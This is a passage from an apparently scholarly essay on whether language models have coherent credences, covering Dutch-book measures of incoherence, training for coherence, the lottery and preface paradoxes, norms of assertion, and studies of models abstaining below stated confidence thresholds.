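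It is hard to believe that these students had no credences about Linda, because they were plainly confident that she was a feminist and doubtful that she worked in a bank. Someone who thinks credences must be coherent could more plausibly say that the students' answers misreported coherent opinions. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". But Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in bets. They asked students to bet on a sequence of colours that might turn up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, even when they could win real money. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't be more likely to appear.

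A strict requirement of coherence would also be very hard for any finite thinker to meet. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) points out that checking whether a large set of credences is coherent is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. If credence required perfect coherence, we could hardly ever be sure that anyone with many related opinions had credences.

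Alternatively, coherence is only a norm, which real credences can break. This fits the students much better, but there must be some limit to how far credences can break it. Suppose someone gave .9 to every proposition we mentioned, even when one was the negation of another. She would give .9 to rain and .9 to no rain, so her numbers wouldn't help her decide whether to take an umbrella. Because they would do so little to guide her, they wouldn't be credences.

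### Measuring incoherence

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed in the early 2000s that incoherence comes in degrees. They calculated the degree by dividing the guaranteed loss by a measure of how much was at stake, because a bookie can double the loss by doubling every stake. Filbry and colleagues treat Dutch books as a yes-or-no test for the same reason.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a version of this measure, the largest profit that a bookie can guarantee when the stakes add up to one dollar. Against Clara, the bookie sells half of each ticket and makes 10 cents, so her degree of incoherence is .10. This is also the size of the smallest adjustment that would make her credences coherent, if we measure an adjustment by the credence that changes most. Lowering .8 to .7 and .4 to .3 makes them coherent.

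The philosopher Julia Staffel argues that we should want a measure of *overall* incoherence. The measure in Andrews and Sarkar's study depends only on the most incoherent part of a set of credences, so someone with a hundred pairs as bad as Clara's would score the same as Clara. Staffel also argues that people who can't be perfectly coherent can still benefit from being more coherent, which explains how an unattainable ideal can guide them.

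Degrees of incoherence measure how far someone departs from coherence, so they are compatible with the view that coherence is a norm. They also suggest when incoherence makes it doubtful that someone has a credence. Clara's price for the ticket on rain suggests a credence in rain of .8, and her price for the other ticket suggests .6. We can reasonably say that she is fairly confident of rain, without giving an exact number. If the two prices had suggested .9 and .1, there would be little we could attribute to her.

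### Incoherent answers from coherent probabilities

An early test of language models was Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 2 models for stated probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including

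P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The deviations followed a pattern also seen in studies of people. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus signs were close to zero, those with one extra plus sign were too high, and those with two extra were higher still. Larger models deviated less, but none was coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. On this theory, a person has a coherent underlying probability θ but can't read it directly. She draws N samples from it, like imagined rainy and dry days, and combines them with a prior expectation that favours neither answer. If β is the strength of that prior, her average report is

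(N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

Suppose N is 10 and β is 1, and the underlying probabilities of A, "B and not A" and "A or B" are .3, .2 and .5. The average reports are .333, .25 and .5. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum exceeds it by .083 because the prior pulls each small probability towards one half. An agent could therefore give incoherent reports while having coherent credences. A rival theory, that random noise corrupts the samples, predicts the same pattern, and the models' answers couldn't distinguish the two theories.

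If N is the same for every question, the formula keeps average reports in the right order, so it doesn't explain why most people rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". It could explain this if people drew fewer samples for conjunctions. If "bank teller" has an underlying probability of .05 and people draw ten samples, the average report is .125. If "feminist bank teller" has an underlying probability of .04 and they draw only four, the average is about .19. The data also don't establish that the models had underlying probabilities. Even a model that answered .5 to everything would deviate more on sums with more extra plus signs, though the models' answers did vary between events.

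### Forecasts in separate conversations

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models on forecasts of share prices. They showed each model a share's previous 60 daily returns and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked the model to state the probability of each event in a separate session, and did this for 100 combinations of share and date.

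In one especially incoherent case, a model gave a probability of .4000 to one range, .3833 to the next and .8167 to "one or the other", although the first two add up to only .7833. A bookie who staked a third of a dollar on each of the three events would make just over a cent whatever the share did.

The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B's violations were small but too large to come from rounding, and they weren't mainly random, since 95 per cent of its answers were identical in all five repetitions.

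Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B much less coherent. Its guaranteed profit rose significantly when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent, and rose most when the user expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. Such remarks could have this effect by pulling every answer towards .70. If each answer moved a fifth of the way, probabilities for the four ranges that originally added up to 1 would add up to 1.36.

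When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. This matters for the earlier question of whether credences belong to a model's weights or to a single conversation. If they belong to the weights, the answers from separate sessions are the opinions of one incoherent agent. If they belong to conversations, the 14 sessions are more like 14 people with one opinion each. Clara can think that rain is .8 likely while Sophia thinks that dry weather is .4 likely, and neither of them is incoherent. In that case the single-prompt result is the relevant one, and GPT-OSS-120B is almost coherent. It may only be adjusting its answers until they fit, as a student does when the percentages in a table have to add up to 100. But someone who resolves a conflict she notices between her opinions is doing what the norm of coherence requires.

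The strongest current models are often close to coherent even across separate conversations. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven of them for stated probabilities about matters that depend on something unknown, such as whether the source of a report is careful or careless. The law of total probability says that

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z), summed over every possible state z

Suppose a model assigns probability .6 to the source being careful, and assigns the report probability .9 of being true if the source is careful and .5 if it is careless. It should then assign the report an overall probability of .6 × .9 + .4 × .5, or .74. Potash asked for all these probabilities in separate calls and compared the direct answer with the calculated one. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, .37 on a log-odds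 scale, compared with .08 and .12 for the best two models.

All seven models were nearly perfect on most of the problems that stated every number, where coherence requires only correct arithmetic. The larger gaps appeared when a claim combined several parts and the evidence was in words such as "usually". Those problems test credence better because the model has to form its own estimates.

Potash also repeated some questions in three wordings, to separate persistent violations from those that vary with the wording. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap of .26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero across wordings, and their estimated persistent part was .11, which was statistically compatible with zero. Gemini's was .28. Potash concludes that Gemini's judgments are inconsistent, while GLM's are mainly unstable. This distinction is useful, but even persistent violations may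 not come from the model's credences. The pull towards one half in Zhu and Griffiths's explanation affects only the reports, and it would also persist across wordings.

### Violations that depend on the measure

Some apparent violations come from treating the wrong thing as a credence. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) imagines a language with only four sentences: p, "not p", q, and "p or not p". A model assigns one quarter to p, one quarter to q, and zero to "not p". That leaves one half for "p or not p", which has to be true. According to the paper, a bookie could exploit these probabilities. But they sum to one across the four sentences because a text can continue in only one way, whereas p and "p or not p" can both be true. The example therefore shows the need for a bridge principle linking output probabilities to credences more than it shows that the model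 is incoherent.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) avoid this problem by asking yes-or-no questions and comparing two measures on the same model. They took 160 texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. They tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, and Jev, a commercial system that returns a probability instead of text. For Qwen, they used both stated confidence and the answer probability, normalised as in Hofweber and colleagues' Yes-No approximation.

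| Number tested | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answer probability | .293 | .74 | 196 of 480 | 4 of 480 |
| Qwen, stated confidence | .122 | 1.05 | 10 of 480 | 47 of 480 |
| Jev, returned probability | .064 | 1.05 | 1 of 480 | 31 of 480 |

Qwen's answer probabilities for a statement and its negation usually added up to less than 1, and its stated probabilities to slightly more than 1. The two measures can't both accurately reflect one set of credences, so at least part of the incoherence comes from how the researchers elicited the numbers. For the label "entailment", the average answer probability was .11 that it applied and .42 that it didn't. The model's credence in "entailment" would be .11 based on the first figure and .58 (1 − .42) based on the second.

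The Bayesian Sampler can't explain Qwen's answer probabilities. Its prior pulls the reported probabilities of a proposition and its negation towards one half by equal amounts, so on average they should still add up to 1. It also implies that the probabilities of the three labels should add up to more than 1, but Qwen's added up to .71. Jev's added up to 1.14, which fits that prediction.

Matta and colleagues compared all three kinds of number on a reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, and found that extreme confidence can look like coherence. On two-step questions, the model's stated confidence deviated from the product rule by only .060 on average, but mainly because the model was nearly certain of everything, and the rule holds when every probability is 1. Its stated confidence in rival answers to the same question added up to a total that differed from 1 by an average of 5.055. Sampling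 frequencies over rival answers automatically add up to 1, since they are shares of the same runs, but they deviated from the product rule by .257.

They also report that sampling frequency was higher for a two-step question than for its easier second step in 31 per cent of cases, and they attribute this to the model. Some of these cases may not be incoherent. Suppose a model mistakenly believes that Sofia Coppola directed *Fight Club*. If we ask where the film's director was born, it may answer "New York" in every run. If we then tell it that the director was Fincher and ask where he was born, its answers may vary. Its confidence has fallen because it has learned who the director was, which is consistent with the probability axioms. The comparison reveals incoherence only if being right about the whole question would also make the model right about the second step, which isn't so when the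 model has the first step wrong.

### Whether the norm applies at all

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish irrational systems, which break norms that apply to them, from *arational* ones, to which the norms don't apply. A toaster is arational, for example, so its lack of coherent credences doesn't make it irrational. They think language models trained only to predict text are generally arational, but that models trained further for truthfulness are subject to the same norms of coherence as people.

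Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence matters because it serves the aim of truth. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, so contradictory opinions are bound to misrepresent it. A pre-trained model learns from text by people who contradict one another and sometimes themselves. A model that reproduces such text might give both p and "not p" more than .5, and Hofweber and colleagues see no reason to require coherence of it. Once training rewards truthfulness, Joyce's theorem becomes relevant, because it shows that incoherent credences are further from the truth than they need to be.

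Disagreement between authors isn't enough to produce this result. If 60 per cent of authors accept p, the rest reject it, and the model imitates a random author each time, it will answer yes to p with probability .6 and yes to "not p" with probability .4. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* found that models trained on artificial texts do combine their authors' judgments in proportion, one sentence at a time. The resulting yes-or-no opinions can be inconsistent. Suppose one author accepts p and q, another only p, and a third only q. Two thirds accept p and two thirds accept q, but only one third accept both, so a majority vote accepts p and q separately but rejects "p and q". These proportions are still coherent as credences.

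Dragonevskiy identifies a way that accurate prediction does lead to incoherence. Suppose half the authors in a corpus accept p and half reject it, and those who accept it tend to write formally. A model that predicts the text perfectly might give p a probability of .7 after a formal question and .3 after a casual one. A trader could buy a ticket on p from the model for 30 cents by asking casually, then sell it back for 70 cents by asking formally. More data wouldn't remove this gap, because style is evidence about who is writing. This supports Hofweber and colleagues' view of pre-trained models, since the model has made no mistake in the only task it was trained for.

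Post-trained models are harder to assess because, on Hofweber and colleagues' account, they are required both to be rational and to match their training text. An inconsistent answer may therefore mean that the model is irrational or that it has correctly learned inconsistent text. To distinguish these cases, they propose training models from scratch on text whose inconsistency they control. In preliminary work, the models' probabilities varied with the degree of incoherence in the text, which they take as a sign that rational norms have some effect. But a model that only predicted text and had no beliefs would give the same result.

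We can also criticise incoherent numbers without attributing beliefs to anything. A railway timetable that lists the same train as leaving at two different times is defective, even though it believes nothing. Li and colleagues point out that a company may use a model's probabilities to decide whether to flag a claim, and the decision shouldn't depend on whether someone phrased the question positively or negatively. This is a good reason to demand coherent numbers from pre-trained models too, but a model whose numbers are coherent may still have no credences.

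### Coherence by correction and by training

A short program could make any set of numbers coherent after the model has produced them, for example by replacing every .8 and .4 with .7 and .3. It could do the same for random numbers, so coherence that comes only from such a correction is no evidence that the model has credences. The correction also does not guarantee better answers. When Dragonevskiy corrected the answer probabilities of a small model in this way, accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent on pairs of statements and their negations but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent on pairs of paraphrases.

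Training for coherence is more interesting because it changes the model itself. People also learn coherence partly from teachers who correct them, so coherence isn't disqualified because it came from training. But it matters whether the training changed something that works as a credence or only the answers to a certain kind of question.

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models on artificial texts and found their degrees of belief inconsistent. When the models were trained further on texts they had generated themselves, their degrees of belief gradually became coherent, although nobody supplied the right answers. In the related work on aggregating judgments, self-training made the models' opinions more informative as well as more consistent, so the models weren't just abandoning opinions that conflicted. Betz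 and Richardson also report that self-training seemed to help the models adjust other beliefs when they received new evidence. Such adjustment is better evidence of credence than coherence alone, because responding to evidence is part of a credence's causal role. But the training texts described a very simple world, and the result may not carry over to models trained on ordinary text.

Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to avoid Dutch books, taking its normalised answer probabilities as its credences. At each step, the program calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement posed in Russian and in English. It then adjusted the model to reduce that profit while also training it on factual questions.

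In the first experiment, the trader's typical guaranteed profit from negations fell from .237 to .003 per unit staked, but two of the four runs failed badly. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, both of which let the model avoid losing to the trader. In one, the model gave every statement a probability of .5. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. A second experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, and eight of its ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The profit from negations fell to .0015, and accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent for models trained on the facts alone.

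Dragonevskiy proposes that a model understands a set of words to the extent that no trader of limited ability can profit from its credences in this way. The collapsed runs are a problem for this definition. A model that consistently reversed the truth about which mountains are higher could be immune to every such trader, as could a devoted believer in a detailed fantasy. Dragonevskiy accepts that coherence isn't sufficient for knowledge. It isn't sufficient for credence either, since a program that looked up coherent numbers in a table would also be immune.

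Coherence that extends beyond the trained cases is better evidence. The guaranteed profit also fell, from .0036 to .0015, on sets of three statements such as "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C", which the training never used. This suggests that the model learned more than a trick for answering negated questions. But the profit was already so small that there was little room for improvement. The approach was also less reliable on a 7-billion-parameter model, where one run in four collapsed on factual questions.

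A researcher could test whether the training changed the model's credences by looking at behavior that the training never rewarded. Suppose the original model gives .8 to "this bridge is safe" and .4 to "this bridge is not safe", and the trained model gives .7 and .3. We could ask both models to plan a delivery route, without mentioning probabilities, and vary the length of the detour that avoids the bridge. If the original model's choice depends on whether the instructions describe the bridge as possibly safe or possibly unsafe, and the trained model makes the same choice either way, the training has probably affected the state that guides its decisions. If the two models plan the same routes and differ only when someone asks for a probability, the training has taught the model to give coherent answers without changing its credences, if it has any.

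## When a high probability amounts to belief or licenses assertion

Sophia believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Her credence that tomorrow will be sunny is only .52, so she doesn't believe that it will be. If a language model has credences, we can ask which of them are high enough to be beliefs, and how high a credence must be before the model may state the proposition as a fact. Coherence doesn't answer either question, because a credence of .52 can be coherent.

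### The Lockean thesis

The simplest answer is that believing p is having a credence in p above some threshold t. The American philosopher Richard Foley called this the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. It can be either a definition of belief or a norm about what a person ought to believe. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) uses a formal definition of this kind, with a threshold of at least one half and less than 1. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) states the norm that believing a proposition is rational if its probability exceeds the threshold.

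Suppose a nervous passenger has a credence of .9999 that her plane will land safely, yet can't bring herself to believe it. She is a counterexample to the definition of belief as high credence, but not to the norm that people should believe what they have high credence in, because a defender of the norm can call her irrational.

A threshold of 1 would be too strict. Someone with a credence of 1 in p would risk everything she owns on p to win a cent, and few people would do that even for the claim that Vienna is the capital of Austria. A threshold below one half would be too lax, because a person with coherent credences could then believe both p and not-p. The thesis doesn't specify where the threshold lies between these limits.

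### The lottery and the preface

Any threshold below 1 causes trouble when we combine beliefs. Suppose the threshold is .99 and a lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Clara's credence that ticket 1 will lose is .999, so she believes it will lose, and she believes the same of every other ticket. Many philosophers accept closure under conjunction, the principle that someone who believes several things should also believe all of them together. By this principle, Clara should believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose, although she is certain that one will win. Henry Kyburg published this lottery paradox in 1961.

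Her credence that all the tickets so far will lose stops exceeding the threshold at the tenth ticket, when it drops from .991 to .990. Raising the threshold to .9999 wouldn't help, since the paradox would return in a lottery with 100,000 tickets.

The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, arises without any lottery. An author has written a book that makes 50 claims. She has checked them all, her credence in each is .95, and she regards them as independent. Her credence that every claim is true is

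.95⁵⁰ ≈ .08

If the threshold is .9, she believes each claim in the book, and she also believes, with a credence of about .92, that the book contains a mistake. Authors often admit this in their prefaces, and we think them modest rather than confused. The preface is a harder case than the lottery for anyone who wants to keep closure, because we could tell Clara not to believe of any ticket that it will lose, but we can hardly tell the author not to believe anything she wrote.

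### Giving up conjunction or moving the threshold

Kyburg and Foley both gave up closure under conjunction. The obvious drawback is that we often reason from several beliefs at once, but a Lockean can explain why this usually works. The chance that a conjunction is false is never greater than the sum of the chances that its parts are false, so a conclusion that follows from two premises with a probability of .999 each has a probability of at least .998. With 50 premises at .95, the sum is 2.5, so the bound no longer guarantees the conclusion any probability above zero. Reasoning from a single belief p is always safe, because whatever follows from p is at least as probable as p.

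A critic will still object that the author knows her beliefs can't all be true. The Lockean can answer that she has no better option, since any of the 50 claims she dropped would be 95 per cent likely to be true. This answer seems right for the preface but is less satisfying for the lottery, where many people feel that Clara shouldn't have believed ticket 1 would lose in the first place.

Other philosophers let the threshold vary with the context or with what is at stake. Suppose Clara is 97 per cent sure that her train leaves at 9.15. That may be enough for belief if she is going on a day trip. If she would lose a job by missing the train, she checks the timetable again, and on this view she doesn't yet believe that it leaves at 9.15. Whether she believes it would then depend partly on what she stands to lose, even though her evidence is the same in both cases. One can avoid this odd result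 by saying that she believes it both times but acts on it only when the stakes are low. Varying the threshold doesn't remove the lottery paradox unless the threshold rises with the number of tickets.

Belief could instead depend on the question a person is considering. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) develops a proposal on which the person rules out an answer if the more probable answers have a total probability of at least t, and believes that one of the remaining answers is true. If the question is which ticket will win, no answer is more probable than any other, so Clara rules out none. If the question is whether ticket 1 will win, "no" has a probability of .999, so she rules out "yes" and believes that the ticket will lose. Her beliefs about any one question can't conflict, because they all follow from a single set of remaining answers. But she gains or loses the belief that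 ticket 1 will lose just by changing the question.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb keeps closure and requires more than a high credence for belief. On his theory, a belief must stay sufficiently probable given any proposition that the person doesn't disbelieve. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) calls this theory the Humean thesis.

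Clara's credence that ticket 1 will lose is .999, but it drops to .5 given that the winner is ticket 1 or ticket 2. If the threshold is one half, she can therefore believe that ticket 1 will lose only if she disbelieves that the winner is one of those two. The same goes for ticket 1 paired with any other ticket, so she would have to believe that every ticket will lose. Since she knows that one will win, she can't believe of any ticket that it will lose, and the paradox does not arise.

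Stability is too easy to upset. Suppose Clara's credence in rain is .90. While she thinks only about whether it will rain, this belief is stable. Now suppose she also thinks about the lottery, and considers the proposition that either it will stay dry or ticket 1 will win. She can't rule this out, and given that it is true, her credence in rain is .0009/.1009, or less than .01. On Leitgeb's theory she no longer believes that it will rain, although the lottery has nothing to do with the weather. Leitgeb accepts that what a person believes depends on how finely she divides up the possibilities, but this is a serious drawback of keeping closure in this way.

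He also has to reinterpret the preface. In 2014 he suggested that an author who publishes a book commits herself only to the claim that the vast majority of its statements are true. This is plausible for the author of the 50 claims, whose credence that at least 45 of them are true is about .96. But it doesn't explain her attitude to a particular claim on page 12, which she seems to believe outright.

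### High credence from bare statistics

Some high credences don't seem to be beliefs, wherever we put the threshold. In an example from Lara Buchak, someone steals your phone from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present. Your only other evidence is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake did it should be 10/11, or about .91, but most people think you shouldn't believe that he did.

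Before a lottery draw, Clara's credence that her ticket will lose is .999, yet many people would say that she doesn't believe it will lose. After the draw, she reads in the newspaper that ticket 542 won. The newspaper misprints one result in 500, so her credence is .998, and she believes what she read. If those people are right, she believes the report but didn't believe the more probable proposition that her ticket would lose, so no single credence threshold can account for both cases. A natural explanation is that the newspaper's report depends on the result, while the odds would have been the same even if her ticket had been the winner.

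A Lockean can reply that Clara did believe her ticket would lose, since she made no plans for the prize money. She lacked knowledge, and people may be mistaking that for a lack of belief. The reply works better for Clara than for Jake, because we would blame someone who treated Jake as a thief on this evidence, even privately.

If the objection is sound, a high probability in a language model may not be a belief either. Suppose a model gives .95 to the claim that a certain composer, born in Vienna, was Austrian. That probability may come from biographies of the composer, or only from the general pattern that most people born in Vienna are Austrian. A researcher could test this by replacing the composer's name with an invented one. If the probability stayed at .95, it probably came from the general pattern.

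### Knowledge, belief and credence norms of assertion

People sometimes assert things they don't believe and often don't assert things they do, so we need a separate account of when an assertion is proper. Timothy Williamson holds that one should assert only what one knows. This explains why it is wrong to tell Clara "Your ticket didn't win" after the draw but before anyone has seen the result. It also explains why "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds strange.

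A belief norm requires only that speakers believe what they assert, and a credence norm requires only that their credence in it is high enough. With a threshold of .99, the credence norm permits the remark about Clara's ticket. Its defenders can still say that the remark is improper because it suggests that the speaker has seen the result.

Weaker norms give a more plausible verdict when a well-supported claim turns out to be false. Suppose Clara tells a tourist that the museum is open, as its website says, but a flood closed it ten minutes ago. She didn't know that it was open, so she broke Williamson's rule. Williamson would say that she has an excellent excuse, while his critics think that she did nothing that needs excusing.

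In Jennifer Lackey's best-known example, a schoolteacher called Stella is a creationist, but she recognises that the scientific evidence supports evolution and teaches her pupils that humans evolved. She neither knows nor believes what she asserts, yet she seems right to assert it. Lackey concludes that speakers should assert only what it would be *reasonable* for them to believe. By a standard like this, a model could make well-supported assertions that are no evidence of what it believes.

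### Confident guesses and long answers

Language models often make assertions that would violate all of these norms. Suppose a model assigns a probability of .30 to David Fincher having directed a film and .14 to each of five other directors. A program that always selects the most probable answer will write "David Fincher directed it". If the probabilities are credences, the model is 70 per cent confident that this statement is false.

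We might still say that the model *thinks* it was Fincher. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in 2016 that ordinary belief is weak. For example, someone can say she thinks a certain horse will win even though she gives it less than an even chance. If this counts as belief, a model could express a belief by picking the most likely answer. But then belief wouldn't require a high probability, and a user who learned that a model believed something would have little reason to rely on that belief.

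In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. It stated all three flatly, but the variation suggests that no date had a high probability. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) also reports that models assert false facts as confidently as true ones, although the average log-probability of the answer's tokens separates right from wrong answers fairly well, with scores from .73 to .86, where .5 is chance.

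Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Such grading rewards a model for asserting its best guess, however improbable.

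*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin 2026) tries to do without a threshold. It trains several small add-ons to one model and treats each as a separate predictor. The system commits to an answer only if the lowest probability that any predictor gives it exceeds the highest that any gives to a rival. On multiple-choice questions it committed in 73 to 91 per cent of cases and was right in 89 to 98 per cent of those. But the chosen answer can still be improbable, because agreement among the predictors shows only that the ranking is robust. If all the predictors gave "Fincher" .30 and each rival .14, the system would commit to Fincher.

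The preface paradox also arises for long answers. If a model writes a biography with 50 claims like the author's, the biography has the same 8 per cent chance of containing no mistake. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, each claim would need a probability of about .998. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, which they rarely are in a real biography. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get many claims wrong together, so at the same overall error rate, more of its other biographies will be entirely right. Even so, a probability threshold that is adequate for one sentence can be far too low for a page.

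### Answering only above a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in the instructions for a test. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's credence in its answer is c, the expected score for answering is

c × 1 − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the model's credence c is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of .75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3). A model with a credence of .80 can therefore expect to gain .80 − (.20 × 3) = .20 points by answering, while a model with a credence of .70 can expect to lose .20 points.

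This amounts to a credence norm of assertion, with a threshold the questioner sets to suit the stakes. It doesn't settle what the model believes when it declines to answer. But varying the threshold is a way to measure the model's credence, as varying the price of a ticket is. If a model answers a question at a threshold of .5 but not at .75, its credence in its answer should be between the two.

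Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) present the proposal in a *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and test four leading models. According to Dongsun Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), their scoring gives one point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and t points for abstaining. (This is not the Moon who wrote with Jackson.) Answering then has an expected score of c and abstaining a score of t, so the rule is the same. The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of .75 and .9 they all scored lower than a model that never answered would have.

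### Whether models respond to the threshold

Other tests have found that models respond less to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* raised the penalty for a mistake from 0.1 points to 100, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from about .09 to .99. The ten models tested on a very hard exam hardly changed how often they abstained. At penalties of 10 or more, only 26 per cent of GPT-5-mini's choices to answer or abstain were the ones its stated confidence called for. When the researchers made the choice for it by applying the threshold to its stated confidence, its average score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −.54 to −.09. Telling models explicitly to use their confidence in deciding made almost no difference.

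Stating the threshold in the prompt may help, because the model then doesn't have to infer it from the penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that abstention rose with the instructed threshold, but that confidence had too little weight in the fitted decisions. An extra point of confidence offset only about .66 points of threshold. With no threshold in the prompt, Gemma 27B was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was 38.6 per cent, so it gave some answers that it rated as probably wrong.

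Moon tested whether a high rate of abstention shows that a model is following the threshold. The main study used 12 versions of four small open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of .75, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. Adding the instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from .5 to .9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

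As Moon acknowledges, the models might have had very low confidence. If a model's credence in nearly every answer was below .5, it should abstain at all three thresholds, and the flat rate under the added instruction would be consistent with following the rule. Without the instruction, however, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, and one model did this with 40 per cent of the questions. No fixed credence can explain these reversals, although random error could produce some of them, and the wording of the threshold might change the model's confidence.

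In another experiment, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average response was .037. A gradual response in the right places could score as low as .22, which is still far higher. Some models seemed to rely partly on their own estimate instead of the stated one. When the prompt contained the same numbers but no actual question, the average rose to .182. The models' failure to adjust therefore can't be due only to poor estimates of their own accuracy, since they also failed when the prompt supplied the estimate.

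Training can make a model respond much better to the threshold. In an earlier attempt, researchers put a random threshold in each prompt and rewarded the model by the formula above, but it behaved the same at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces this to the training algorithm, which samples a group of replies to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If half the replies are right and half are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 at a threshold of .5, and 1 and −9 at .9. Both pairs become 1 and −1 after this rescaling, so training does not penalise mistakes more heavily at the higher threshold.

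He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, gradually at first, to keep training stable. As the threshold rose from .1 to .9, their model with 4 billion parameters increased its abstentions from about 19 to about 49 per cent of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the 90 per cent required at the highest threshold. The model did worst on obscure facts. On competition mathematics, abstention rose steadily even when the researchers changed the threshold in steps of .01.

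The results are averages over many questions, so they don't establish that this model has a credence in each answer and compares it with the threshold. He and colleagues explicitly don't assume that one underlying confidence explains the model's decisions about a given question at different thresholds. Testing that would require checking, as Moon did, whether the model ever answers a question at a high threshold that it declines at a lower one. Changing the wording would also help. Moon trained a different model to abstain according to the threshold, and at .75 it answered only 1 per cent of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer more than 90 per cent.

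### Whether models' beliefs are stable

A model's high credence can disappear as soon as the conversation moves on. Dies and colleagues adapted Leitgeb's theory to measure this in 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words.

They first trained a probe to read a model's activations and assign each statement three probabilities, for true, false and neither. The "neither" examples were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. If "true" was the most probable of the three, they counted the statement as one of the model's beliefs. If "neither" was the most probable, they counted the model as suspending judgment. A model's threshold for belief was the lowest probability of "true" among its beliefs, which could be as low as one third.

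For each belief P, they then probed sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x was another statement that the model didn't disbelieve. The stability of P is the share of these statements that leave it above the threshold t:

γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P given x) > t) / (number of x tested)

Leitgeb's theory requires a score of 1. A typical model averaged .88 for cities, .74 for words and .71 for drugs. Many of these beliefs would therefore fail his test, though most survived most of the statements.

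Stability also differs from high probability. A belief's probability predicted less than half of the variation in its stability. Statements that were more or less stable than their probabilities would suggest in one model tended to deviate in the same direction in others, but the correlations were modest, with medians between .23 and .31. Dies and colleagues note that this agreement could reflect features of the statements or the shared method of measurement as much as relations among a model's beliefs.

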